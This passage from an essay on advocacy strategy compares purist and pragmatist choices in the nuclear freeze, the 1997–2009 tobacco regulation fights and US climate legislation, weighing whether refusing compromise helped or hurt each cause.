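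The timing fits Wittner's account of Reagan's language better than his account of the treaty. Reagan softened his tone while the freeze was strong. But he had proposed eliminating those missiles in November 1981, when large protests in Europe were already putting pressure on him but the freeze was not yet a national force. The Soviet Union accepted only after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, when the American movement was well past its peak. Reagan also seems to have disliked nuclear weapons long before the freeze, as Paul Lettow argues in *Ronald Reagan and His Quest to Abolish Nuclear Weapons* (2005). The movement probably helped Reagan's advisers who wanted to negotiate, but it's hard to credit it with much more.

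Refusing the softened resolution would probably not have helped. The freeze needed Reagan's signature and Soviet agreement, and its supporters in the House had no majority for anything stronger. Accepting the resolution did not make a later freeze harder to get, which is one mark of a partial deal worth taking. If the movement made a mistake, it was treating the resolution as its main goal. Congress could stop a weapon through spending bills without anyone else's consent, and opponents of the MX missile did better that way. In 1985 Congress limited the MX to 50 missiles, half the number Reagan wanted. In 1992 it temporarily halted nuclear tests, with Hatfield among the sponsors, enacting one of the freeze's three demands a decade late.

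### A ban without the countries that have the bombs

The coalition of governments and activists behind the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons chose the opposite strategy. Because the nuclear powers had blocked or diluted disarmament proposals for decades, the coalition wrote a total ban without them. In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the treaty, and it came into force in January 2021. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which led the activists, won the Nobel Peace Prize.

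By the autumn of 2025, 74 states had joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states and no member of NATO had. A treaty binds only the states that join it, so this one has not outlawed any existing warheads. Its supporters hope it will stigmatize nuclear weapons, as earlier treaties helped to do for landmines and chemical weapons, and that governments and banks will gradually give in to the pressure. That could take decades, and the nuclear powers are modernizing their arsenals in the meantime. The campaigners got the law they wanted with hardly any compromise on its text, because the governments that would have insisted on compromise stayed away from the negotiations.

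## Should health groups have traded legal immunity for tobacco regulation?

In 1997 the biggest cigarette companies offered to accept rules that nobody had managed to impose on them. In return they wanted legal immunity, meaning protection from some or all lawsuits over the harm from smoking. American health groups split over the offer, and people on both sides later published accounts of it.

### The offer

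In May 1994 Mississippi's attorney general, Michael Moore, sued the tobacco industry for the public cost of treating poor smokers. By the end of 1997, 41 states had sued. Smokers were also suing in large groups through class actions, and whistleblowers had released internal documents. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), under commissioner David Kessler, had claimed authority over cigarettes. The companies had lost only one case in nearly 40 years, but according to Bloch, Daynard and Roemer (1998) the industry wanted protection from potentially unlimited damages. By 1996 the companies were secretly talking to several attorneys general.

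Health advocates united in condemning these talks when they heard about them that summer. Stanton Glantz, a professor of medicine in San Francisco and a leading opponent of a deal, says in Multinational Monitor's *What's Good for Tobacco is Bad for Public Health* (1998) that the health groups agreed in October 1996 not to make a deal. But a prominent advocate took part when the talks resumed in April 1997.

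Matthew Myers, a lawyer who had worked on tobacco policy since 1980, was a leader of the National Center for Tobacco-Free Kids, later renamed the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. He described the meetings as a government witness against the companies, in the Department of Justice's *United States' Written Direct Examination of Matthew L. Myers* (2005). Moore and Bruce Lindsey, an adviser to President Bill Clinton, each phoned to ask him to attend. On April 3 he met the chairmen of Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds at a hotel in Virginia, and the meetings continued until June. Myers worked on the health provisions. He says he made clear that he was only an adviser, because he had not asked other health groups for permission to speak for them.

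Advocates criticized Myers despite this distinction. According to Bloch and colleagues, most thought it was simply wrong to join secret negotiations with the industry. Some predicted, correctly, that outsiders would take his presence as the movement's approval. His defenders replied that advocates could not stop the talks, so someone had to argue for public health.

The negotiators announced their deal on June 20, 1997. The companies would pay $368.5 billion over 25 years. They would stop advertising outdoors, sponsoring events under brand names and putting people or cartoons in advertisements. They would also pay for programs to discourage smoking and help smokers quit. If teenage smoking did not fall by 30% in five years, 50% in seven and 60% in ten, they would owe $80 million for each percentage point of shortfall, up to $2 billion a year.

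In return, the deal would settle the states' suits and the pending class actions. Future plaintiffs could not bring class actions or win punitive damages, which punish a company beyond compensating the victim, and the deal would cap the industry's total liability. Only Congress could grant these protections, so none of the terms would take effect until it passed a law.

Weissman criticized these terms that summer in *The Great Tobacco Bailout*. The companies could deduct the payments from their taxes and spread them over 25 years, so he estimated the real cost at $122 billion. That is probably too low, because he discounted future payments by 10% a year on top of inflation. The penalties for teenage smoking came to little more than a nickel a pack, and a company that had followed the rules in good faith could recover 75% of its share.

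The deal also cut back the FDA's authority, which a federal judge had upheld in April. The agency would have to hold trial-like hearings before restricting nicotine, the industry could fight any such rule by arguing that it would create a black market, and a ban on nicotine would have to wait 12 years. Even the American Cancer Society and the American Medical Association, which favored a settlement, wanted these provisions changed. Weissman did think the companies would raise prices by 60 to 70 cents a pack to cover their payments, and that this might be the deal's best result. Wall Street analysts expected it to cut smoking by 10 to 15%.

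### ENACT and Save Lives

By the fall of 1997 two coalitions had formed. The National Center organized ENACT (Effective National Action to Control Tobacco), which included the American Cancer Society, the American Heart Association and the American Medical Association. Opponents of immunity founded Save Lives, Not Tobacco, which grew to more than 350 groups, most of them small state and local organizations. The American Lung Association was the only large national health charity that unequivocally opposed legal protection for the industry.

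The pragmatists thought the right to sue was worth little because people had so rarely won. They also argued that even a successful lawsuit could not secure some of the industry's concessions, most clearly limits on advertising. The First Amendment protects commercial speech, so a law imposing those limits might not survive. According to California Healthline's *Health Groups Unite Against Immunity*, the industry lawyer Meyer Koplow said companies would never restrict their advertising voluntarily without protection from lawsuits. The pragmatists thought falling share prices had created an opportunity that might not last. Meanwhile, about 3,000 American children were becoming addicted every day.

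The Save Lives coalition made a moral argument and a forecast. Citing the medical maxim "first, do no harm," it argued that immunity was a harm and refused to trade it for the benefits of regulation. It insisted that Congress preserve every legal avenue against the industry, including class actions and punitive damages. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader added that if the worst industry won immunity, every other industry would ask for it too.

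Opponents of the deal predicted that the movement would get a better one by waiting. Minnesota's attorney general, Hubert Humphrey III, pointed out that a lawyer for the states had said six months earlier that it was foolish not to settle. Since then a smaller company, Liggett, had made damaging admissions and a judge had upheld the FDA's authority. In a letter to the deal's supporters, Nader denied that the alternative to the deal was "a stagnant status quo." Weissman, who quotes both men, argued that each front helped the others, because lawsuits produced documents, which led to new regulation.

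The opponents disagreed about whether to seek a national law. Glantz saw little need for one. He argued that the industry had far more money than the health groups, so it had the greatest advantage in large political fights. In a town, advocates could usually raise enough to win, and extra industry spending made less and less difference. Kessler and C. Everett Koop, a former surgeon general, did want a national law, but with stronger terms and no concessions. In July 1997 a committee they led concluded that the deal fell far short of sound policy, and most organizations toned down their enthusiasm. In September Clinton declined to accept the deal as written.

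The quarrel became personal. According to Washington Monthly, one group picketed the National Center with leaflets that showed Myers's picture and said "WANTED FOR SELLING OUT THE PUBLIC'S HEALTH." Opponents also spread a false story that the Center expected to make millions from administering the settlement money. Such suspicions spread more easily because Myers had not kept important advocates informed during the talks.

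In February 1998 Koop and Kessler tried to reunite the movement. Twenty groups, including the National Center and the American Lung Association, signed a letter against immunity for "past, present or future misdeeds," and newspapers reported that the rift had largely healed. But Bloch and colleagues report that five members of ENACT surprised Koop and Kessler by releasing their own letter, in which they offered to support a law that addressed liability "in some limited way."

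### The McCain bill

In March 1998 Republican leaders in the Senate, afraid that Democrats would use the issue against them, asked Senator John McCain to write a bill. McCain consulted the White House, the attorneys general, Koop and Kessler, but excluded the tobacco companies. According to Time's *McCain's Big Deal*, the committee approved the bill by 19 votes to 1. The price had risen to $506 billion, and cigarettes would cost $1.10 more a pack within five years, compared with 68 cents under the 1997 deal. The bill would also give the FDA more power.

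The bill gave the industry less protection, replacing the ban on class actions and punitive damages with a yearly cap on what the companies could be made to pay. Bloch and colleagues put the cap at $6.5 billion, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Defeat of Tobacco Bill* puts it at $8 billion. McCain was convinced the companies would accept once they realized their terms would only get worse.

The companies walked away instead, saying the bill would bankrupt them. They spent $40 million ($50 million according to The Christian Science Monitor) on advertisements attacking it as a tax increase, and the health groups could not afford to answer. McCain's reasoning would have been sound if the companies had expected to lose in Congress, but they evidently thought they could win. The bill would have cost them $138 billion more than the 1997 deal, so $40 million was a small sum by comparison.

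The industry had already turned against the bill when the purists got their vote. In May, the Republican Judd Gregg and the Democrat Patrick Leahy proposed an amendment in the Senate to remove the liability protections, and Save Lives lobbied hard for it. Clinton opposed it because he thought it would endanger the bill. On May 21, a motion to kill the amendment failed 37 to 61, according to Senate Democrats' *Senate Roll Call Vote #00145* (1998).

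Those 61 votes came from opponents of immunity, mostly Democrats, and from senators, mostly Republicans, who hoped the amendment would sink the bill. *Tobacco Bill Suffers Setback Over Liability-Limit Vote*, a Media Awareness Project report, counts only 16 other Republicans and 20 Democrats on McCain's side.

Dick Durbin, a Democrat who voted against the cap, argued that a tougher bill might bring the companies back to negotiate, and that Congress could then restore some limit on liability. He was treating the refusal of immunity as a negotiating position. Save Lives could not credibly do the same, because its principles ruled out any limit the companies might have wanted.

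Other senators then added their own priorities to the bill. ENACT complained on June 12 that two amendments diverted nearly all the money meant for health programs, though it still supported the bill (Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, *ENACT Coalition Calls On Congress To Push For Restoration Of Public Health*, 1998). Another amendment limited the fees of lawyers who sued tobacco companies. These lawyers are paid only if they win, so the limit would have discouraged many suits, giving the companies a new protection after opponents had removed immunity from the bill.

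Fifty-seven senators voted on June 17 to end debate and 42 voted against, according to Voteview's *105th Congress > Senate > Vote 459* (1998). Supporters needed 60 votes, and the Republican leadership withdrew the bill. Both coalitions condemned its defeat, but some members of Save Lives were privately relieved.

### What happened without a federal deal

The state lawsuits gave the purists their best evidence. Four states settled without granting immunity: Mississippi for $3.3 billion in July 1997, Florida for $11.3 billion in August, Texas for $15.3 billion the following January, and Minnesota for $6.1 billion in May 1998. Earlier states were also entitled to any better terms that later states obtained, so Florida's agreement brought down billboards in Mississippi as well. The Minnesota case forced the companies to disclose millions of internal documents, many of which the 1997 deal might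 have kept secret for years. Glantz wanted the remaining states to keep settling one at a time, each asking for slightly more than the last.

That did not happen. Myers explains in his Department of Justice testimony that the four states with some of the strongest cases had already settled. Many of the remaining attorneys general cared mainly about money, and with the McCain bill dead they could no longer offer the companies any protection that needed Congress's approval. In November 1998 the other 46 states signed the Master Settlement Agreement, worth $206 billion over 25 years. Including the four earlier settlements, the companies owed the states about $242 billion, roughly a third less than they had offered in 1997. The agreement ended the states' suits but left smokers free to sue.

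The Master Settlement Agreement had much weaker health provisions than the 1997 proposal. It banned cartoons in advertisements but still allowed human figures, and it let each company keep one brand sponsorship. Stores could still put up tobacco signs outside, even near schools. The companies faced no penalty if teenage smoking stayed high. The states could spend the money on anything, and some used it to repair potholes and close budget gaps. Jayawardhana, Bradford and colleagues (2014), in *Master Settlement Agreement (MSA) Spending and Tobacco Control Efforts*, found that states that received more settlement money per person tended to have weaker tobacco control.

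In March 2000, the Supreme Court ruled five to four that Congress had never given the FDA authority over tobacco. This badly weakened the purists' case. Glantz had said in 1998 that he did not expect the FDA to lose, and that if it did, the newly released documents would help it reissue its rule. But the agency lacked the legal power to make such a rule, so new evidence could not help. Advocates who wanted the FDA to regulate cigarettes had to go back to Congress.

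### The 2009 act

The Senate approved FDA authority over tobacco in 2004 and 537 groups endorsed it, but opponents in the House held it up, according to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Public Health Groups Urge Congress to Include FDA Tobacco Authority* (2004). Congress passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act in June 2009. Philip Morris supported it, and the act gave the industry no immunity from smokers' lawsuits.

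| | June 1997 deal (never enacted) | 1998 Master Settlement | 2009 act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection from lawsuits | No class actions or punitive damages, and a limit on total liability | Ended the states' own suits only | None |
| FDA authority over cigarettes | Yes, with extra hurdles; could ban nicotine after 12 years | None | Yes, but the FDA cannot remove all nicotine or ban cigarettes |
| Penalty if teenage smoking stayed high | Up to $2 billion a year | None | None |
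| Money for public education and helping smokers quit | About $2 billion a year, rising to $3 billion | $300 million a year for five years, for education only | No dedicated fund |

Purists attacked this law too. Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009), in *Compromise or Capitulation*, argue that tobacco companies accept short-term losses to protect their long-term interests. In 1970, for instance, the companies gave up broadcast advertising, which also ended the free anti-smoking messages that broadcasters had been required to air in reply. Those messages were hurting sales more than the commercials helped. Glantz and colleagues think the 2009 act will similarly help Philip Morris, because it tends to preserve the existing market, which Philip Morris leads, and lets the company present itself as responsibly regulated. Industry representatives also sit, without votes, on the committee that advises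 the FDA.

They also object that the bill's terms dated from years when Republicans seemed likely to dominate Washington, and that its supporters did not reopen them after Barack Obama won the 2008 election. This is a fair criticism of pragmatists, who are reluctant to change a fragile agreement they spent years assembling. But the rest of the tobacco industry had just spent years blocking a bill that Philip Morris, its largest company, supported. Supporters had reason to doubt that a tougher bill would have passed with Philip Morris against it.

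The bargain again included preemption. Congress let the 1965 labeling law's ban on state advertising rules lapse in 1969, but the 1970 law that took cigarette ads off television restored it with no end date. In 1998 the National Academies urged Congress to repeal the ban, and the 2009 act largely did so, nearly 44 years after the original deal. A clause that looks temporary can last for decades if the industry keeps enough allies in Congress to renew it, which matters for AI bills that would preempt state laws for a few years.

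The act also added a new preemption clause that bars states from setting their own standards for what goes into cigarettes. States had earlier used this power to make companies produce cigarettes less likely to start fires, while the industry blocked federal action. But states and cities kept broad power over sales, and Massachusetts and California have since banned the sale of menthol cigarettes, which Congress had exempted from its own ban on flavors. The new clause was much narrower than the 1965 one.

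Glantz and colleagues correctly predicted years of lawsuits, though not always for the reasons they gave. The act required large pictorial warnings on cigarette packs. A federal appeals court struck down the first set on free speech grounds in 2012, and the companies also challenged the new set that the FDA issued in 2020. The law's value also depends on who runs the FDA. In July 2026 health groups sued to overturn FDA guidance that let companies sell unauthorized e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches, according to the American Lung Association (2026). Lawyers from the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, the association's old opponent, are helping with the case.

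### The opportunity of a lifetime

Michael Pertschuk was a former chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, a veteran of the 1965 labeling fight and a friend of Myers. In *Smoke in Their Eyes* (2001), he defends Myers and asks how the movement's leaders, "heroes all, nonetheless blew the opportunity of a lifetime." According to Publishers Weekly, he accepts that the industry and its allies undermined the McCain bill but says the "killing blows" came from within the movement. The case for blaming the movement is much weaker for the defeat of the McCain bill in 1998 than for the rejection of the 1997 deal.

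Purists are to blame for the failure of the McCain bill only if keeping the liability cap would have won three more votes. The industry had rejected the bill with the cap still in it, and most of the bill's opponents objected to taxes and FDA regulation. House Republican leaders were also determined to scale the bill back if the Senate passed it. At the time, the National Center for Tobacco-Free Kids (1998) itself blamed the industry, alleging in a complaint to the Federal Election Commission that apparently illegal conduct by the companies had directly affected the Senate vote.

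The better version of Pertschuk's argument is that health groups should have united behind the 1997 deal while the companies still supported it. It rests on four assumptions:

- Clinton would have backed the deal. This is likely, since he seemed open to limits on liability and mainly needed cover from prominent health groups.
- Congress would have passed it without making it worse. This is doubtful. That summer the industry's friends had already slipped a clause into a budget agreement that let the companies count a new cigarette tax towards their settlement payments.
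- The advertising limits would have worked. Critics pointed out that Marlboro advertisements in Britain had stayed effective without the cowboy.
- The lawsuits that smokers gave up would have achieved little. In 2000 a Florida jury awarded smokers $145 billion in punitive damages in a class action, the kind of case that the deal would have ended, but Florida's courts threw the award out. Smokers have won many smaller cases since, without threatening the companies' survival.

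Glantz's alternative was to refuse a national deal and keep suing and passing local laws. This strategy assumed that the states would go on settling separately and that the FDA would win in court, and neither happened. Givel and Glantz (2004), in *The "Global Settlement" with the Tobacco Industry*, still call it a success. They found that by then advocates had achieved many of the deal's policies and several that went beyond it, but not FDA regulation. That is a large exception, and Glantz was assessing his own advice. Some of the gains might also have come under the deal, although he says it would have preempted many state and local laws.

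Bloch and colleagues also had a stake in the dispute. Michele Bloch co-chaired Save Lives' communications committee, and Richard Daynard had represented plaintiffs against the industry. Yet their article is fair to ENACT, and they thank Pertschuk for his suggestions. They mainly blame Congress and the industry's money, and concede that sound legislation may have had no chance. But they think the movement's failure to unite behind a common strategy did real damage. This assumes that both coalitions could have accepted the same strategy, even though ENACT was willing to limit liability to get a law and Save Lives existed to prevent such limits.

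The 1997 deal probably failed more because people who wanted a national law kept trying to improve it than because Save Lives rejected immunity outright. Koop and Kessler demanded stronger terms, the White House asked for $1.10 a pack, and ENACT's own members wanted tougher penalties and a freer FDA. Each demand was reasonable, but together they went beyond what the companies would accept, and opponents of immunity made it harder to offer the companies more legal protection in exchange.

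With hindsight, the health groups should have been willing to accept some limits on damages in exchange for FDA authority and money to help smokers quit. They should not have accepted the June 1997 text unchanged, because it weakened the FDA too much. It is uncertain whether the companies would have agreed to a compromise, and by the spring of 1998 they had withdrawn from negotiations. Refusing immunity preserved smokers' right to sue, but the law that eventually passed was not stronger on every point. The 1997 terms would have let the FDA ban nicotine in cigarettes from about 2009 if it met a demanding standard of proof, while the act that Congress passed in 2009 forbids such a ban.

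## Did climate hardliners advance or block legislation?

Climate campaigners have repeatedly faced the same choice as the tobacco groups, in Congress, at the ballot box and in talks with European governments. Hardliners deserve less blame and less credit than the two camps usually give them. When a bill failed, its other opponents usually had enough votes to defeat it without the left, and the laws that passed came after elections had produced friendlier majorities.

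### Cap and trade in Congress

Under cap and trade, a government limits total emissions and issues permits that companies can buy and sell. In 2007 several large environmental groups and corporations formed the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP) to get Congress to adopt such a system. According to *Naming the Problem*, a 2013 report by the political scientist Theda Skocpol, members paid $100,000 a year and their chief executives took part in the bargaining, which settled details such as how many permits each industry would get. USCAP published its blueprint in January 2009, and in June the House passed a bill along similar lines, known as Waxman-Markey, by 219 votes to 212.

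The companies had a stronger position in the USCAP talks than the environmental groups. A company could bargain for favorable terms inside USCAP while its trade association lobbied against the result. The environmental groups' strategy depended on reaching an agreement, and they could not campaign for a tougher bill without breaking it. Skocpol says the groups steadily made concessions on free permits and on offsets, which let a polluter pay for emission cuts elsewhere instead of making its own.

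Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and 350.org thought the approach was too friendly to business. Their opposition hardened in the spring of 2010, when Senate negotiators were willing to end the Environmental Protection Agency's authority to regulate greenhouse gases under the Clean Air Act. The Sierra Club also objected to this trade, which, like the 1965 cigarette law, offered a new statute in return for limits on an agency's authority. In July, Senate Democratic leader Harry Reid gave up without a vote because no version was close to the 60 votes it needed.

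The left did not sink the bill. Forty-four House Democrats had voted against Waxman-Markey. A few, such as Dennis Kucinich, thought it too weak, but most came from districts that were conservative or depended on coal, oil or farming. No Senate Republican would support any version, and Democrats from coal and oil states were reluctant. Greenpeace's endorsement would not have won over any of these legislators.

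The groups involved explained the bill's failure differently. Some Washington insiders told Skocpol that the recession had made the bill impossible, and others that it would have passed if Barack Obama had put it ahead of health reform. She points out that the first explanation implies they should not have tried, and the second that they had nearly won. Dan Lashof of the Natural Resources Defense Council, a leading member of USCAP, blamed Republican obstruction and Obama, and suggested bringing more businesses into the bargaining. Critics on the left concluded that USCAP had conceded far too much to companies that walked away anyway. Some thought a direct attack on the oil industry could have roused the public after BP's Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010. Skocpol finds this implausible, since nobody had spent the previous months organizing such protests. She also faults the left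 for never asking whether it could have helped pass a basic cap and strengthened it later.

Skocpol's own explanation starts with the Republican Party. The League of Conservation Voters scores members of Congress from 0 to 100 on environmental votes, and the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican grew from 29 points in 1990 to 73.5 in 2010. USCAP was counting on Republicans such as John McCain, who had sponsored climate bills, but by 2010 he faced a primary challenger backed by the Tea Party. Grist also attributed the failure to the radicalization of conservatives and thought the details of the policy mattered much less.

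The second part of Skocpol's diagnosis bears more directly on hardliners. Health reform passed the same Congress, and she gives some of the credit to Health Care for America Now, a coalition of unions and community groups that raised $47 million over two years. The coalition attacked insurance companies and demanded a "public option," a government plan that would compete with private insurers. When the Senate would not accept it, the coalition dropped the demand in the final weeks and kept pressing Democrats to vote yes. The climate campaign had no similar coalition. Its funders paid for insiders to bargain and for television advertisements about green jobs, and in a May 2009 poll only 24% of Americans said they understood what "cap and trade" meant.

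This describes well how a flank can be useful, but the comparison gives the health coalition too much credit. The Senate had already passed a health bill with 60 Democratic votes before the party lost its sixtieth seat, and Democrats could finish through a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority. In April 2009, 67 senators had voted to keep cap and trade out of that procedure. An equivalent climate coalition might have forced a Senate vote, but it probably could not have won it. Skocpol calls the failure "quite unsurprising" given the 60-vote rule and the regional split among Democrats.

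After the legislation failed, the Environmental Protection Agency kept the powers that the left had defended. Obama used them to tighten standards for cars and, in 2015, to set limits on power plants. The Supreme Court froze the power plant limits before they took effect, and in 2022 it narrowed the agency's authority. In 2025 the Trump administration moved to abandon the scientific finding on which all these rules rested. The powers had some value, but like the Food and Drug Administration's claim over tobacco, they were less secure than the people who refused to trade them had assumed.

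### Washington State's carbon tax

In Washington State, part of the climate left opposed a carbon tax on the ballot. The economist Yoram Bauman founded Carbon Washington and collected about 350,000 signatures for the measure, Initiative 732. It would have taxed carbon dioxide at $15 a ton at first and $25 a year later, rising slowly to $100. The state would have returned almost all the money by cutting its sales tax from 6.5% to 5.5%, sending rebates to low-income working households and nearly abolishing a tax on manufacturers. Bauman hoped conservatives would support a tax that didn't enlarge the government.

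A larger coalition of environmental, labor and racial justice groups, the Alliance for Jobs and Clean Energy, wanted to spend the money on clean energy and on the communities that pollution hurt most. *Can Pigou at the Polls Stop Us Melting the Poles?* (Anderson, Marinescu and Shor, 2019) describes how the two sides discussed a compromise but failed to reach one, partly because of miscommunication. Bauman's group went ahead with the initiative, and most members of the Alliance either opposed it or, like the Sierra Club, declined to support it.

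Some of their objections were about justice. Aiko Schaefer of Front and Centered, a coalition of 60 social justice and community groups, told Inside Climate News (*Washington State Voters Reject Nation's First Carbon Tax*) that pricing carbon and then giving the money away in tax breaks "is not something we could support." The groups also felt that Bauman had left them out of the drafting. They worried about the budget too, because state analysts expected the initiative to lose about $225 million a year, although other estimates put it close to neutral. Governor Jay Inslee, a Democrat who had made climate his main cause, also opposed it over the budget. The Alliance predicted that a tax that paid for green projects would do better with voters.

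Initiative 732 won 40.75% of the vote in November 2016. Some evidence suggests that the split on the left mattered. The share of undecided voters rose from a fifth to nearly a third during October, as one would expect when voters' usual advisers disagree. The initiative's supporters also spent more than twice as much as its opponents. In a post-election poll described by Naked Capitalism (2018), almost 30% of voters said the tax was "too flawed" and that they wanted to wait for a better one. The initiative fell about nine points short of a majority, so the opposition on the left could have decided the result if a third of those voters would otherwise have voted for it.

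But people who vote against a tax have good reason to tell a pollster that they would like a better one. In 2018 the Alliance put its own alternative on the Washington ballot, Initiative 1631, which would have spent the revenue largely on clean energy, forests and water. The left was far more united this time, but the measure lost with 43.44% of the vote. Compared with the 2016 tax, it did 3.3 points better in liberal precincts and 0.7 points worse in conservative ones. Anderson and colleagues found that a precinct's ideology, measured from its votes on other ballot questions, explained about 90% of the variation in support.

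In a separate summary of the research, Anderson estimates that 67% of Democrats and Greens supported Initiative 732 in 2016, compared with 7% of Republicans and Libertarians. If conservative support had stayed the same, about 83% of Democrats and Greens would have had to vote yes for the initiative to pass.

The 2018 result doesn't clearly show what unity would have achieved, because opponents spent $31.6 million against that year's measure, over $13 million of it from BP, and only $1.4 million against the 2016 measure. A united left might have done better than either campaign if the oil industry had spent little. But the industry had little reason to spend in 2016 while environmentalists were also opposing the measure, and it would probably have spent much more against one that looked likely to pass. Opposition from the left probably reduced support for Initiative 732 by several points but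 probably did not decide the result. The Alliance's forecast was also wrong, or at least only partly right, since its own measure lost.

It is also hard to say which side was more radical. After the 2016 vote, the Alliance published a draft plan with a tax of only $15 a ton, which would rise faster than inflation only if the state met emission targets that the draft had not yet specified. That was about half the tax in Initiative 732, according to *The 2016 Washington state carbon tax referendum* (2016), published by the Carbon Tax Center, which had campaigned for the initiative. The Alliance refused to compromise on who would get the money but was fairly flexible about the carbon price.

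Washington's legislature eventually adopted a carbon price, after Democrats won control of the state Senate and widened their House majority from 50–48 to 57–41. In 2021 they passed the Climate Commitment Act, a cap-and-trade system that invests the proceeds, by 27 votes to 22 in the Senate. Eberhard (2021), in *Washington State Leads the Nation on Climate Action*, mainly credits those elections. She also notes that legislators negotiated this act, whereas advocacy groups had negotiated the ballot measures among themselves. BP, under pressure from shareholders and lawsuits, paid for publicity supporting the act.

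Front and Centered opposed this law too. Rosalinda Guillen, a farmworkers' advocate in the coalition, told InvestigateWest that cap-and-trade systems "allow corporations to pay to pollute." Opponents pointed out that California's system had not cleaned the air in neighborhoods next to refineries and power plants. Many of them preferred a rival bill for a $25 tax, but the senator who chaired the relevant committee sponsored the Climate Commitment Act.

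The act nevertheless answered several of their objections. At least 35% of the investments must directly benefit vulnerable people in heavily polluted areas, and regulators must make the air there as clean as in neighboring areas. The state can also bar individual polluters from using offsets if they worsen the air there. The supporters who negotiated these terms probably deserve more credit than the groups that refused to support the bill, but the refusals showed legislators which parts of the bill the left most objected to.

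In 2024 a hedge-fund manager, Brian Heywood, financed a ballot measure to repeal the act, but about 62% of voters rejected the measure, according to Hu's *Washington voters uphold the state’s pioneering climate law*. By then the system had raised more than $2 billion, some of which had paid for public transit, heat pumps and electric school buses. Amazon, Microsoft and some oil and gas companies joined the campaign to keep the act. The Alliance had been right that spending the money would build support, but that support came after people had seen the spending and had to vote on losing it.

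The groups that rejected the 2016 tax can therefore say that a law closer to their wishes followed and that voters have defended it. But the tax would have started in 2017 and the cap did not start until 2023, and the state's emissions had been rising for most of the previous decade. If the initiative was going to lose anyway, though, their refusal caused little of that delay.

### From divestment to the Inflation Reduction Act

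After cap-and-trade legislation failed, 350.org and its co-founder, the writer Bill McKibben, turned to a campaign that did not need legislative approval. From 2012 they urged universities, churches and pension funds to sell their shares in fossil fuel companies. The agenda was radical because it sought to stigmatize a legal industry, but the tactics were mostly petitions, campus sit-ins and speeches.

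Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman studied the campaign's effect on the wider debate in a paper published in final form in 2019. According to Vox (2017), they assembled a large database of newspaper stories about climate change from 2011 to 2015, tracked mentions of McKibben, 350.org and divestment, and looked at how the rest of the debate changed. In the University of Michigan's *A seemingly symbolic action shifted the climate change debate*, Hoffman said that the coverage took marginal issues "and made them mainstream." One example was stranded assets, meaning oil and coal reserves that would lose their value if governments limited emissions. Writing in The Conversation, the researchers concede that the campaign's own objective was largely impossible to achieve, but argue that the campaign made room for more moderate proposals.

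The finding can be reconciled with Simpson and colleagues' experiments, in which extreme demands did little for moderates, because the two studies measured different things. An extreme demand can change what journalists write about over several years without changing how a reader rates a milder group five minutes later. The newspaper study is weaker evidence of cause and effect, because other changes between 2011 and 2015, including a fall in coal companies' share prices, could have made financial arguments about climate more common. It also measured coverage rather than legislation, and Congress did not pass a carbon price in those years or afterwards.

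The Green New Deal had more success in changing what politicians promised. In November 2018 young activists from the Sunrise Movement occupied the office of Nancy Pelosi, who was about to become Speaker of the House, and the newly elected Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez joined them. In February 2019 Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Ed Markey introduced a resolution calling for a ten-year national mobilization to cut emissions, with guaranteed jobs and health care. It would have had no legal force even if passed. Republicans forced a vote on it in March, hoping to embarrass Democrats, and it failed by 57 votes to none, with 43 Democrats and allies voting "present."

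Activists then put pressure on the party's presidential candidates. Sunrise gave Joe Biden's first climate plan an F. After Biden secured the nomination in 2020, he appointed Ocasio-Cortez and Sunrise's leader, Varshini Prakash, to a joint climate task force with supporters of his rival Bernie Sanders. Biden's proposed spending went from $1.7 trillion over ten years to $2 trillion over four, and he promised carbon-free electricity by 2035. This is probably the clearest case in the climate movement of a radical agenda moving a moderate politician. But Biden was also influenced by the pandemic, which had made enormous public spending respectable, and by former staff from Inslee's presidential campaign, who had written much of the detailed policy.

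Congress was harder to move because Democrats had 50 Senate seats and needed Joe Manchin of West Virginia, a coal state. In the autumn of 2021, House progressives refused to vote for an infrastructure bill that Manchin wanted unless a much larger climate and social spending bill was ready to pass with it. This was a sensible use of leverage, because they were withholding something he valued and had said what they wanted in return. Most of them gave way in November, and the House passed the infrastructure bill by 228 votes to 206. Six progressives, including Ocasio-Cortez, voted no because they expected Manchin to abandon the larger bill, which he did in December.

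The six were right about Manchin's next move, but he came back. In July 2022 he and the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, announced the Inflation Reduction Act, with about $369 billion for energy and climate, mostly as tax credits. He had already forced Democrats to drop a $150 billion program that would have rewarded utilities for adding clean power and penalized those that did not. In return for his vote, Democrats also made concessions to the fossil fuel industry:

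- For ten years, the government could approve new wind and solar projects on federal land only if it had recently offered land for oil and gas drilling. It could lease new areas of sea for wind farms only if it had offered 60 million acres for oil and gas in the previous year.
- The government had to revive offshore oil and gas lease sales that it had canceled or that a court had blocked.
- In a side agreement, party leaders promised to support faster permits for energy projects and the completion of the Mountain Valley gas pipeline, which starts in West Virginia.

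The Center for Biological Diversity and the Climate Justice Alliance opposed the deal, largely out of concern for the people who would live near the new drilling. Sunrise criticized it but wanted it to pass. The Senate approved it by 51 votes to 50, with the vice president breaking the tie, and every House Democrat voted for it, including the six who had voted against the infrastructure bill. Energy Innovation, a research firm, estimated that the act would avoid at least 24 tons of emissions for every ton that its oil and gas provisions added.

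The hardliners in Congress behaved much like the health coalition that Skocpol admired. They asked for far more than they could get, used their votes to bargain, and then voted for what was left. Outside groups could oppose the deal without defeating it because nobody in Congress followed them, but the law would have failed if even one Democratic senator had.

In July 2025 a Republican Congress repealed much of the act without a single Democratic vote. The credits for buying electric cars ended that September, and those for improving homes ended at the end of the year. Wind and solar projects can claim credits only if they started construction by July 4, 2026 or are running by the end of 2027. Credits for batteries, nuclear power, geothermal energy and carbon capture survived, with new restrictions. Democrats had hoped that factories in Republican districts would protect the whole law, and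 in 2024 eighteen House Republicans asked their leaders not to repeal every credit. That may explain why some credits survived, but nearly all of the eighteen who were still in the House voted for the repeal.

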